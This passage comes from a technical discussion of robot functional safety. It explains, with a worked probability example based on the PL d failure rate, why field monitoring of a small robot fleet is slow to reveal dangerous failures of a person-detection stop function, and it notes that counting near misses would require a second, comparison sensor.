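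The main objection to relying on monitoring is that people may get hurt before anyone learns of the fault. Monitoring is also slow to reveal faults in small fleets. Twenty robots working around the clock accumulate about 175,000 hours a year. If their stop function fails dangerously ten times as often as PL d allows, there is a 17% chance of seeing no dangerous failures in the first year. Many failures leave no trace, because a robot that overlooks a person usually drives past without touching them. To count these near misses, the manufacturer would have to compare the detector's output with that of a second sensor on at least some of the robots it has sold.
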